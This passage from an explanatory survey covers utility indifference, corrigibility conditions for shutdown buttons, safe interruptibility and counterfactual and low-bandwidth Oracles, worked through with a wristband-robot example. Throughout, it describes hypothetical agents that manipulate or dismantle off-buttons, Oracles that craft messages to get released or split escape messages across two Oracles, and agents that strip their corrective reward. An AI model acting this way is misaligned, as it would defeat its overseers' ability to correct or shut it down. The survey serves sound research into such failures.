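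The incentive under the causal counterfactual is weak even when checks are unpredictable. Giving a drink to someone who looks young and has no band loses about 0.007 points, so a tip of 0.01 points would outweigh the loss. The designer can fix this by multiplying the drink reward by 100, which doesn't affect the first decision because the drink reward is the same after every first action.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a deeper flaw in rewards that count only rare events. In its example, an AI has a button that switches it from one goal to another. Very occasionally, a hidden mechanism blocks the button or presses it automatically, and the AI earns reward only in those cases. It therefore has no reason to press the button or to guard it, but it will also accept bets that make sense only if the button has nothing to do with what people want. A robot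 under effective disbelief would likewise accept a deal that gave it one point if a human checked the next guest and took away 50 if not. It would lose about 49.5 points on average, but all the losses would occur in cases that don't count toward its reward.

The other problem in the post is that when the button fails, people may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. This would reduce its reward in exactly the cases that count, so the AI has a reason to prevent them, perhaps by psychological manipulation. The post attributes both problems to the AI ignoring most of what is likely to happen, and expresses doubt that any form of indifference avoids them.

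More frequent checks reduce the share of cases that the robot ignores. Checks that are too rare cause another problem. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warns that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses. If a check happened once in a trillion evenings, an apparent check would more probably be a fault in the robot's sensors. At 1% this is hardly a concern. The Oracle designs reward answers only in a rare event where nobody reads them, so that event must not be too improbable either.

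### A wrong model of how looks relate to age

At the concert where nine guests in ten are minors, only 2 in 11 of the adult-looking guests are adults. Suppose the designer and the robot both still assume that half the crowd are adults. Under all three repairs, the robot then serves the guests who look adult, which means about 30 minors and 7 adults for every hundred guests.

Suppose instead that the formula is out of date but the robot has learned the true proportions. Under the policy counterfactual, the formula gives an adult-looking guest with a band a 67% chance of being an adult, so giving the band and then the drink earns 0.327 points on average. If the robot asks for ID, the formula uses the real age, and the robot earns a point for only 2 guests in 11, an average of 0.182. The robot therefore won't ask for ID even if asking carries no penalty. The event has become riggable by the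 robot's own beliefs, because a check predictably lowers $I_Y$. This is why the paper says to calculate with the agent's own model wherever it differs from the truth. This removes the incentive, but any mistake in the agent's model would then directly affect the reward.

The other two repairs avoid the estimate. If staff write down every check and the designer calculates the score at the end of the evening, the designer can tell from the records which guests count, and the formula needs no assumption about looks. A robot trained on those scores would lose about 0.008 points for each adult-looking guest it gave a band and 0.002 for each one it refused, so it would learn to stop giving them bands. With checks at 1%, that would take a long time, because only one guest in a hundred provides evidence.

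| Method | What it pays for | What it assumes | Staff control through the band | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy counterfactual | Drinks for people who are probably adults | A default policy that separates adults from minors, and an accurate model of age | No | A default of banding everyone gets everyone served; a wrong model can make the robot avoid ID checks |
| Causal counterfactual | Drinks, only when a human checks | Checks that the robot can neither influence nor rule out | Yes, if the band defines the two events | The drink reward gives no guidance about guests who the robot knows won't be checked |
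| Effective disbelief | Bands and drinks, only when a human checks | Checks that the robot can neither influence nor rule out | Yes | No guidance about unchecked guests, and the robot accepts bets that lose whenever nobody checks |

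## Compensating an agent for a change of reward

The three repairs above change which events earn the drink reward. An older form of indifference leaves both of the robot's rewards as they are, switches the robot from one to the other, and adds a one-time compensating reward so that the robot neither gains nor loses by the switch.

### From a detonator to a change of values

The idea first appeared in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) as a way to keep a detonator working. In the paper's example, a person is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI would begin by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, that step would only complicate its plan.

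The designer can arrange this without understanding the AI's goals. The signal to the explosives passes through a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always lets it through and very rarely blocks it. Let $u$ be the AI's utility function, which gives each outcome a value much as a reward does. Given everything that happened before the event, let $U_1$ be the average value if the signal gets through and $U_0$ the average if it doesn't. When the signal gets through, the AI's utility becomes

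$$u - U_1 + U_0$$

If a plan is worth 100 when the explosives fail and 0 when they go off, then with compensation an explosion is worth 0 − 0 + 100, and the AI gains nothing by tampering. This works only if both results are possible. If the AI works out that the signal can't fail, $U_0$ becomes an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement partly for this reason.

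Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applies the same correction to an agent that is still learning its values. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and is evenly split on which of the two is valuable. It knows that its programmers will say "cake" if it asks. Asking therefore leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, each worth half a point by its present values, for a total of 1.5. So it doesn't ask. Armstrong's solution is that an agent switching from $u$ to a new utility function $v$ should receive

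$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

The first expectation is of the reward from $v$ if the switch happens, and the second is of the reward $u$ would have given if the switch had failed. Asking is now worth 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, the same as not asking. After the switch, both expectations are constants and don't affect the agent's choices, so it bakes the cake.

Oddly, compensation makes the agent plan as though its values will never change. Suppose it can earn 5 points today or 6 by waiting until tomorrow, and knows that its utility function will change tonight. It will wait for the 6 points, then collect neither reward because its utility function has changed.

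### The corrective reward

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* restates the idea for an agent that should maximise $R$ until time $t$ and $R'$ afterwards. Just after the change, the agent receives the corrective reward

$$C(h_{t+1}) = V^*(R, h_{t+1}) - V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$$

The first term is the most reward the agent could have expected under $R$, given the history so far. The second is the reward it now expects under $R'$ if it follows its policy $\pi_A$. By Theorem 17, an agent that maximises $R' + C$ acts optimally for $R$ before the change and for $R'$ after it.

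The proof is short. Before the change, the agent's expected total reward is the expected $R'$ plus the expected $C$. Since $C$ subtracts the same expected $R'$, only the average of $V^*(R, h_{t+1})$ remains, which the agent can raise only by doing well under $R$. After the change, $C$ is in the past and can't affect any decision.

For the wristband robot, $R$ is the assessment reward $R_a$, $R'$ is the original drink reward $R_d(X_w)$, and the change comes after the first step. The paper gives the formula for $C$, and the amounts follow from it:

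| After the first step | $C$ | Drink reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot gave a band, no penalty | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot refused a band, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot gave a minor a band, human took it away | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Robot refused an adult, human gave a band | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asked for ID, adult | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asked for ID, minor | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The total reward is always what $R_a$ alone would have given. An extra band still leads to a drink worth a point, but $C$ subtracts that point in advance. The robot therefore hands out bands based on people's looks and then serves whoever has one.

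The protection covers only what the robot does before the change. If it still had wristbands when it reached the bar, it would by then be maximising only the drink reward, so it would put a band on every customer who lacked one. The designer therefore has to schedule the change after the robot's last chance to give out bands.

### Interrupting a robot that is still learning

Interruptions can bias a learning agent even if its reward never changes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though the designer considers the outdoor work more important.

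Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. Another policy, such as one that always stops, briefly chooses the robot's actions. What the robot learns from this depends on its algorithm. Q-learning, the method from the gridworld experiments, moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ for the latest action $a$, taken in state $s$, a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards

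$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A related algorithm, Sarsa, moves it towards

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the robot actually takes next.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 0.1, and let the current estimate for going outside be 0.9. Then a human stops the robot. Q-learning still counts the best available action, carrying a box, so its estimate stays at 0.9. Sarsa counts the stop, and its estimate falls to 0.81. After enough interruptions, a Sarsa robot would avoid going out. The corrective reward for Sarsa is

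$$\alpha\gamma\,\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_{t+1}, a')\big]$$

where $a$ is the robot's own choice and $a'$ the action that the interruption imposed. Here it comes to 0.09, which restores the estimate to 0.9. For Q-learning the correction is always zero, because the update doesn't depend on the action that the robot takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that an interrupted Q-learner can still learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided the environment is finite and every state is reachable from every other. The learner must also keep exploring, so some attempts to interrupt it have to fail. In one schedule that satisfies the theorem, an attempt at step $t$ fails with probability $1/\log t$, which is about 14% at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. Replacing the 1 with a smaller constant would make failures rarer.

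Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, attributes the result to the Q-learner's assumption that it will always choose the best next action, which prevents it from foreseeing an interruption. According to the page, the result probably wouldn't carry over to an agent that understands how a shutdown affects its goals or that can rewrite its own code. The result also depends on how the interruption is modeled. If the robot experiences being carried indoors as an event in its environment, even Q-learning will learn to stay inside.

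### Why would the agent keep the payment?

An agent that can modify itself might remove $C$, since it would neither gain nor lose expected reward by doing so. The indifference paper acknowledges this and suggests subtracting only $(1-\varepsilon)V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$, for some small $\varepsilon$, so that the agent keeps a share $\varepsilon$ of its later reward. According to the paper, this should make $C$ more stable, and the agent would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes, but it gives no proof.

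For the wristband robot, keeping a share $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as reducing the drink reward to $\varepsilon$ of a point, so the earlier threshold of 1/297 applies. The robot gives everyone a band again if $\varepsilon$ is above that threshold. If $\varepsilon$ is below it, the robot decides who gets a band by their looks, but would presumably give up $C$ for any benefit worth more than 1/297 of a point per attendee.

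### Five conditions for an off-switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask what a shutdown button requires besides indifference. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Their test case is an agent with a normal utility function $U_N$ and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, and they list five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
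2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

A fixed payment for shutting down is hard to get right. If it is too low, the agent resists. If it is too high, the agent might do harm on purpose so that people press the button. Even a perfect amount becomes too low if the agent wins the lottery. Soares and colleagues therefore use a payment that depends on the agent's first action $a_1$:

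$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1]$$

This meets the first condition. Before the button becomes relevant, the agent acts like a $U_N$-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it, which satisfies one reading of the fifth condition.

It fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Software that ignores the button is worth 100 in normal operation and −1,000 in a shutdown, and software that stops safely is worth 99.9 and 0. If someone presses the button, the agent with the unsafe software receives a payment of 1,100, which raises its total from −1,000 to 100. With the safe software, its total is only 99.9. It chooses the unsafe software because the payment makes up for any damage that occurs only in a shutdown.

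Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, write that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure. Their claim conflicts with Arbital's account, at least for the 2010 proposal. The formula seems to support Arbital's account, since subtracting $U_1$ also compensates the agent for any loss that occurs only when the signal gets through. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong accepts that an indifferent AI may dismantle its off-button if it needs the raw materials. He proposes combining indifference with more active measures, and still thinks it very valuable that the AI has no motive to disable the button.

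### Pressing the button when the coin lands tails

The second and third conditions also fail, as Benja Fallenstein pointed out in 2014. The compensation depends on how well things go if nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the plan is worth 10. For the same reason, the agent would remove a device that presses the button on heads.

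Arbital calls such a button an "improbability drive" and describes a related design in which the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at 25%. That agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

Armstrong's random event addresses this problem because whether the signal gets through doesn't depend on the coin, so pressing the button on tails doesn't lead to compensation for heads. But the agent acts as if any signal it receives will be blocked, and would bet on that at terrible odds. Soares and colleagues mention these bad gambles as a remaining flaw, and effective disbelief has the same flaw.

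The corrective reward in Theorem 17 avoids the coin problem in another way. It is calculated from the history up to the change, which already includes the coin's result. If the coin has landed tails, $V^*(R, h_{t+1})$ is 0, and the arm achieves nothing.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects more broadly that indifference treats the symptoms. The commenter thinks an agent should accept correction out of something like intellectual humility, which nobody yet knows how to model. The indifference paper ends with a similar hope for agents that actively help people improve their rewards.

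### Doing without the payment

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer serving 21 drinks in a two-hour shift to serving 20, but have no preference between either of these and serving 10 drinks in a one-hour shift. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because adding a small bonus to one option would make an indifferent agent prefer it, but can leave Thornley's agent still without a preference. The proposal is about the timing of shutdown, so it wouldn't help with the wristbands, where every episode has two steps and the robot would still prefer the episodes in which everyone has a band.

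Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the five conditions and argues that indifference removes some shutdown incentives but doesn't ensure honesty or make successors obey. Nayebi replaces the single reward with five measures, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

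For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions at their loosest. An agent that acts without waiting for the human then loses 86 points on the first measure and can gain at most 20 from the task. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game always waits for the human, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages. A further theorem covers longer tasks and agents that create other agents. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the five measures with small errors.

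This removes the need for a compensating reward, but someone still has to supply accurate measures. Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of reward hacking then depends on the quality of the training data and the evaluation. Truthfulness, for example, could be difficult to measure accurately. The assistant gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise, but this depends on the actual state of the world, which neither the assistant nor the human can see in Nayebi's model.

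## Oracles whose answers go unread or come from a short list

An Oracle's answers affect what people do. If a trusted Oracle predicts that a company will fail, customers and investors may leave because of the prediction and cause the company to fail. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore do well either by working out what will happen or by giving an answer that causes what it predicts.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), the companion to the wristband paper, starts from a deliberately pessimistic version of this problem. At least one of the Oracle's many possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it, and once free it would get the maximum possible reward. No honest answer can earn more, so a reward-maximiser sends the message that frees it. The paper proposes two designs to prevent this. A *counterfactual Oracle* earns reward only for answers that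 nobody reads, and a *low-bandwidth Oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers.

### How to score a forecast

The first design needs a score that favours honest estimates. As before, $F$ is the unknown quantity and $o$ the Oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call $S(F, o)$ a *proper scoring rule* if its average is highest when $o$ equals $\mathbb{E}(F)$, the expected value of $F$. A common example is the quadratic rule,

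$$S(F, o) = -(F - o)^2$$

Suppose an Oracle's penalty is the square of its error, and a company's profit will be 4 or 8 with equal probability. Answering 6, the expected profit, scores −4 either way, while answering 8 scores −16 or 0, an average of −8. Some other sensible-looking penalties don't favor the expected value. If a company earns nothing with probability 60% and 10 otherwise, its expected profit is 4, but an Oracle that loses one point per unit of error does best by answering 0.

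There is a general recipe for proper rules. Take any differentiable function $g$ whose graph is strictly convex (curved upwards) and set

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o)$$

This is the height, at $F$, of the tangent to the curve at $o$. Its average over $F$ is the tangent's height at $\mathbb{E}(F)$. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the best choice is $o = \mathbb{E}(F)$. With $g(o) = o^2$, the formula gives $2Fo - o^2$, which is the quadratic rule plus $F^2$. The extra term doesn't change the best choice of $o$ as long as the Oracle can't influence $F$.

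Even an honest forecaster can raise its score by influencing $F$, if it is able to. Under the quadratic rule, a correct estimate scores minus the variance of $F$ on average, so more predictable events score higher. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the probabilities are more extreme. Suppose, as in an example from Rubi and Johannes's *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, that an event would have an 80% chance of happening if the Oracle announced 80%, and a 30% chance if it announced 30%. The first forecast averages −0.16 under the quadratic rule and the second −0.21, so an Oracle that maximises its score announces 80%, whether or not anyone wants the event to happen.

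### Reward only when nobody reads the answer

An episode with a counterfactual Oracle goes as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of $F$, and the Oracle gives an answer $o$.
2. A random device decides whether an *erasure event* $E$ happens. Its probability is small, say 1%.
3. Without an erasure, the Oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits until $F$ is known, and gives the Oracle its score.

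With $I_E$ as the indicator variable of an erasure, the reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

Only the erased episodes contribute, so the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The answer can't influence $F$ in those episodes, at least if the scoring system is secure. A message that would free the Oracle gains it nothing, because by the time anyone reads the message, the episode has ended with a reward of 0. The wristband robot's causal counterfactual also gave reward only in rare, checked cases.

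The Oracle can answer several questions in one episode and earn the sum of the scores. It can also name the most probable outcome $x$ of some event, together with its probability $o$. Armstrong and O'Rourke score this second kind of answer using $S_g$ with an increasing $g$. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $g(o) = o^2$, naming each outcome with its true probability earns 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 on average, so the Oracle names the first. Under the plain quadratic rule the averages are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so it would name the least probable outcome, because it can be most certain whether that one will occur. The $F^2$ term, harmless when the event is fixed, affects the answer here because the Oracle chooses which event $F$ refers to.

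The design also commits people to doing some work after an erasure. Asking whether a medical treatment will succeed, for example, is useful only if somebody then tests it. In *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle, Armstrong describes how to get advice on which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The funders commit that, if an erasure happens, they will choose two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the Oracle which team would most consistently outperform a random rival.

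### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number $i$ makes a profit of $26 - i$, so the best earns 25 and the worst nothing. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of the unread profit $u$ plus 60% of the prediction:

$$F = 0.7u + 0.6o$$

The Oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input is a list of 26 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marks the company, and its output is that company's predicted profit. It learns only from erased episodes.

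The researchers plotted the mean squared error in erased episodes and in the other episodes against the number of erased episodes. The error falls to zero in erased episodes but not in the others, because the network predicts what the profit would have been had nobody read the prediction. Under the profit rule, once the network predicts $u$ exactly, the profit after publication is $1.3u$ and the error is $0.3u$. The second curve should therefore level off at a mean squared error of about 19 if people ask about all the companies equally often.

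The result follows from the set-up. A network that only maps 26 inputs to 26 numbers can't plan an escape, so the experiment illustrates the design's predicted behaviour but doesn't test whether the design restrains a capable system.

The figure of 60% is invented, but people do adapt to predictions about themselves. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants repeated a choice task for five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the policy for making them never changed. The participants were adapting to the AI, though an observer might have concluded that the AI was learning.

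### Three profits for one company

For the company whose profit is 6 when the prediction goes unread, the counterfactual Oracle answers 6. Once people read this answer, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead would also be wrong, because the profit would then be 8.88. The only prediction that comes true once published is 10.5, the solution to $o = 4.2 + 0.6o$. Such a prediction is called *self-fulfilling*, or a fixed point. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't calculate this figure, but it follows from their rule.

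An Oracle can reach 10.5 without any strategy. If somebody keeps correcting the forecast to match the last published result, it goes from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and 9.53, and the gap to 10.5 shrinks by 40% each time. Ordinary training on published forecasts would do much the same.

An Oracle that accounts for its influence might predict more than 10.5, depending on the scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, 10.5 earns a perfect score of 0. Under $2Fo - o^2$, which is just as good for unread answers, the score becomes $8.4o + 0.2o^2$, which grows without limit, so the Oracle would announce the largest profit it could express. The prediction would be far too high, but the score would reward the Oracle for pushing up the profit.

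The answer 6 is useful for judging what a company can earn on its own merits. If the Oracle publishes 6, a supplier who needs to know next year's actual sales would want 7.8. A public forecast must be 10.5 for people to rely on it after reading it, but publishing 10.5 raises the profit by 2.7 compared with publishing 6. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world", because anyone who has read it knows that its premise is false. This objection is serious for the supplier, but not for an investor who wants to compare companies before the Oracle has influenced them.

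If the Oracle publishes a forecast for every company, all three figures rank the companies the same way, because they are $u$, $1.3u$ and $1.75u$. The difference between the figures doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which company is best.

### A fixed list of answers

The low-bandwidth Oracle relies on such questions. Its designers write a list $L$ of permitted answers that they are confident are harmless. In the simplest case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can permit every shorter message. People always read the answer, and the Oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards.

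The reward must be *episodic*, which means the Oracle is scored on one answer at a time and gains nothing from later episodes. Otherwise it could spread a harmful message over several answers, each harmless on its own.

A low-bandwidth Oracle can still make self-fulfilling predictions, because people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend *top answer preserving* questions, meaning those where the best answer if the Oracle doesn't answer is still the best after it answers. The worst questions are those where giving an unlikely answer makes it likely.

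Whether a question passes can depend on the reward. Suppose the Oracle names one of the 26 companies as next year's most profitable, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. One of the paper's example rewards gives 1 for naming the company that finishes first, 0 for the one that finishes last, and proportionate amounts in between. A company that would earn 20 if the answer went unread would earn 26 if named, beating the 25 that the best company earns without being named. Every company above it would also finish first if named, so six different answers earn the full reward. If the reward is instead the named company's profit, naming the best company earns 32.5 and naming the runner-up earns 31.2, so the Oracle names the best company. But this holds only because being named raises every company's profit by the same percentage. If it tripled one company's profit from 12 to 36, the Oracle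 would name that company instead.

For questions with no obvious right answer, the paper suggests comparing the Oracle's answer with a random one. To choose a research project, for example, people fund both the Oracle's choice and a random project, and later reward the Oracle by how much better its choice did. Their judgement may be entirely subjective, so the Oracle can serve aims that they would recognise but couldn't define.

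Short answers limit what people can learn, and combining several of them is risky. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. The designers have checked 32 messages, but the two halves can form any of 1,024. If nobody can score the first half until the second arrives, each Oracle can supply half of a message that gets both Oracles released, and both receive more reward than they would for the right answer.

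The danger disappears if people can verify the first half on its own, then reward the first Oracle and shut it down before starting the second. For example, one Oracle might name a region and, after someone checks it, the next might name a town within it.

### Learning from erased episodes

The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the first design as supervised learning on randomly chosen episodes. It stresses that the random choice comes after the Oracle has answered. If the Oracle can't predict the choice, it can't behave well only in the episodes used for training. Learning also continues during use, so the Oracle can adjust when the world changes.

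The companies show why the timing matters. A network might learn to predict the actual profit, including the effect of its own forecast. If it trains only on old records, where no forecast affected profits, training never exposes its mistakes. If answers are instead erased at random 1% of the time, the network would answer about 10.4 for the company whose profit is 6 when the answer goes unread, because people will almost certainly read the answer. In the erased episodes the profit is 6, so training would correct the network.

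Rare erasures make this correction slow. If 1% of answers are erased, the Oracle needs about 50,000 questions to learn from 500 of them. If it also treats the zeros from the read episodes as feedback, its average scores are a hundred times smaller than the real ones, which makes good answers harder to tell from bad ones. Skipping the update in those episodes avoids the problem. An untrained Oracle that tries answers at random might also produce a harmful message, which people would read 99 times in 100. A long, persuasive message seems very unlikely to arise this way, and the designers can reduce the risk by training the Oracle on past data before they let anyone read its answers.

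### Asking a second Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid people from asking another Oracle after an erasure, though they still want the answer. If people read a second Oracle's answer of 6, the company makes 7.8, so the first Oracle should have answered about 7.8. If people ask again after every erasure, each Oracle is in the same position as the one before. They can then all give the same correct answer only if it is the self-fulfilling 10.5, however rare erasures are.

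Rubi and Johannes doubt that people will keep to the rule, since it is easy to ask the same question in other words. The answers to related questions can also reveal the erased answer. In both cases the training data come from a world that the Oracle's predictions influenced.

A reader of Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* suggests that the Oracle should answer as if people will ignore all its future answers too, so that people can ask again. Armstrong replies that with $n$ questions the Oracle would then describe a world of probability $\varepsilon^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of one erasure. With three questions and a 1% chance of erasure, that probability is one in a million, and frustrated users in that world would probably behave oddly. He would rather make erasures rarer, but the Oracle would then learn more slowly.

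The same loop appears when two organisations each have an Oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind both asking about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle answers as if nobody will read its own prediction but people will read the other's. In the company example, each Oracle answers 4.2 plus 60% of the other's answer, and the answers are stable only when both are 10.5. Erasing both answers together, based on a shared random number, would bring them back to 6, but competing companies would have to agree to do this.

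A commenter on their post proposes an Oracle that predicts what would happen in a world where nobody can ever read any Oracle's predictions. Another replies that people in that world would build an Oracle that works. The first answers that the rule should hold there like a law of nature. This would break the loop, but no real episode takes place in such a world, so there is nothing to train on.

Oracles might also cooperate without communicating. A commenter on *Oracle paper* argues that an Oracle that sends a message to free itself has evidence that similar Oracles did the same earlier. It may conclude that one of them is already free and will release it in the moments before it shuts down. An Oracle that considers only what its answer causes would see no benefit in sending the message, since its answer can't change what earlier Oracles did. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces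 this kind of Oracle by default, but one that also treats its answer as evidence could give the same answers throughout training.

Messages from the imagined world could also come from a hostile AI. One entry in *Contest* asks the Oracle to predict the most useful message that its users would write a week later if they hadn't seen its answer. The entrant points out that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message instead. If people asked the Oracle every week, they could relay messages from further ahead, so an AI that arises years later could also send a message back to the present. A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using week-long Oracles for a week after an erasure, which breaks the chain, and to compensate customers for the delay from an insurance fund. An AI that takes over within a single week could still send its message.

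### What training doesn't decide

These objections concern which answer is best under a given reward, but a trained model may follow some other rule that fits the same data. Rubi and Johannes mainly consider an Oracle trained on historical records, in which none of its predictions affected anything. It might learn to predict the real world, a world that never sees its answer, or a world in which some other system makes the predictions, since all three fit the records equally well.

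Random erasures rule out some of these possibilities, as with the network that would have answered 10.4, but others remain. For example, "nobody reads this answer" and "this Oracle doesn't exist" may give the same predictions up to the point where people would respond to the Oracle's absence by building another. Rubi and Johannes want a *consequence-blind* Oracle, one that ignores every effect of its answer when choosing it. They say nobody currently knows how to make training more likely to produce one.

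Even a model that predicts the right imaginary world can choose its answers for their effects on the real one. They compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight and may pick an answer that impresses friends in the real world.

Training also does not determine whether the Oracle considers future questions. A reader of *Oracle paper* objects that the Oracle could put an escape message in every answer until somebody reads one. Armstrong replies that the reward is episodic, so later episodes are worth nothing to the Oracle, and that the designers choose the reward and can train the Oracle episode by episode. But a model that aims for the best total score over its lifetime may behave the same way in training. During use, it could sacrifice accuracy now to get easier questions later. Rubi and Johannes think an episodic Oracle is a plausible default, though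 they know of no way to guarantee or test for it.

They are more hopeful about the choice between 80% and 30%. A model that simply reports its probabilities has no preference between the two self-fulfilling forecasts. It is also simpler than a model that maximises its score. Both must estimate the probabilities, but the second must also calculate what to report, which brings no benefit in training.

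Hudson lists several ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence anyway. It may search through possible predictions and compare their expected scores. Developers or markets may keep the predictors with the best records, which favours those that make their forecasts come true. A model trained on history may also change its behaviour once it detects that people are reading its answers. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes studying Oracle designs with chess programs that advise a weaker player, including some that give advice meant to make the player lose.

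### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a reward-maximiser and remove its reward for influencing people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to train a predictor, which they call Scientist AI, that never develops goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the counterfactual question from the Oracle paper, having the system estimate how probable an event would be if its answer were deleted at once. A second copy of the system can then judge whether showing the answer to people would cause harm, without changing the answer. The method fails if the imagined deletion contradicts the training data, because any probability would then be equally valid.

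Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, place the main safeguard in training. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and no training signal may depend on the effects of its published predictions. Developers may not even choose between two versions of the system by how well their published forecasts turned out. The system can still predict those effects if someone asks. For the company, it could predict that publishing a forecast of $p$ would lead to a profit of $4.2 + 0.6p$. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. If several forecasts would each come true if published, it chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit.

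Bengio and colleagues argue for safety by putting an upper limit on the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. They group all possible predictors by how well they fit the data, take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and multiply it by the most that training could increase such a share. For illustration, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any group and training can raise that share a hundredfold, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. They argue that both factors are small because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which nothing in the training rewards, but they haven't measured either factor. The guarantee also covers only a single predictor, so it doesn't cover cases where two organisations' systems respond to each other.

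Heitzig would remove the Oracle's choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove correct if announced. Whichever number the Oracle picks, it makes a decision about her future that she didn't ask it to make. Heitzig therefore has the Oracle report the smallest set of values that stays correct however the reader narrows it down.

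Under certain conditions, this set is the interval between the outcome if the Oracle says nothing and the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. The main conditions are that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that the reaction to a range of values never falls outside the reactions to the individual values in it. For the company, the interval runs from 6 to 10.5. If investors react to any single value in it, the resulting profit is also in the interval. For example, reacting to the midpoint, 8.25, leads to a profit of 9.15.

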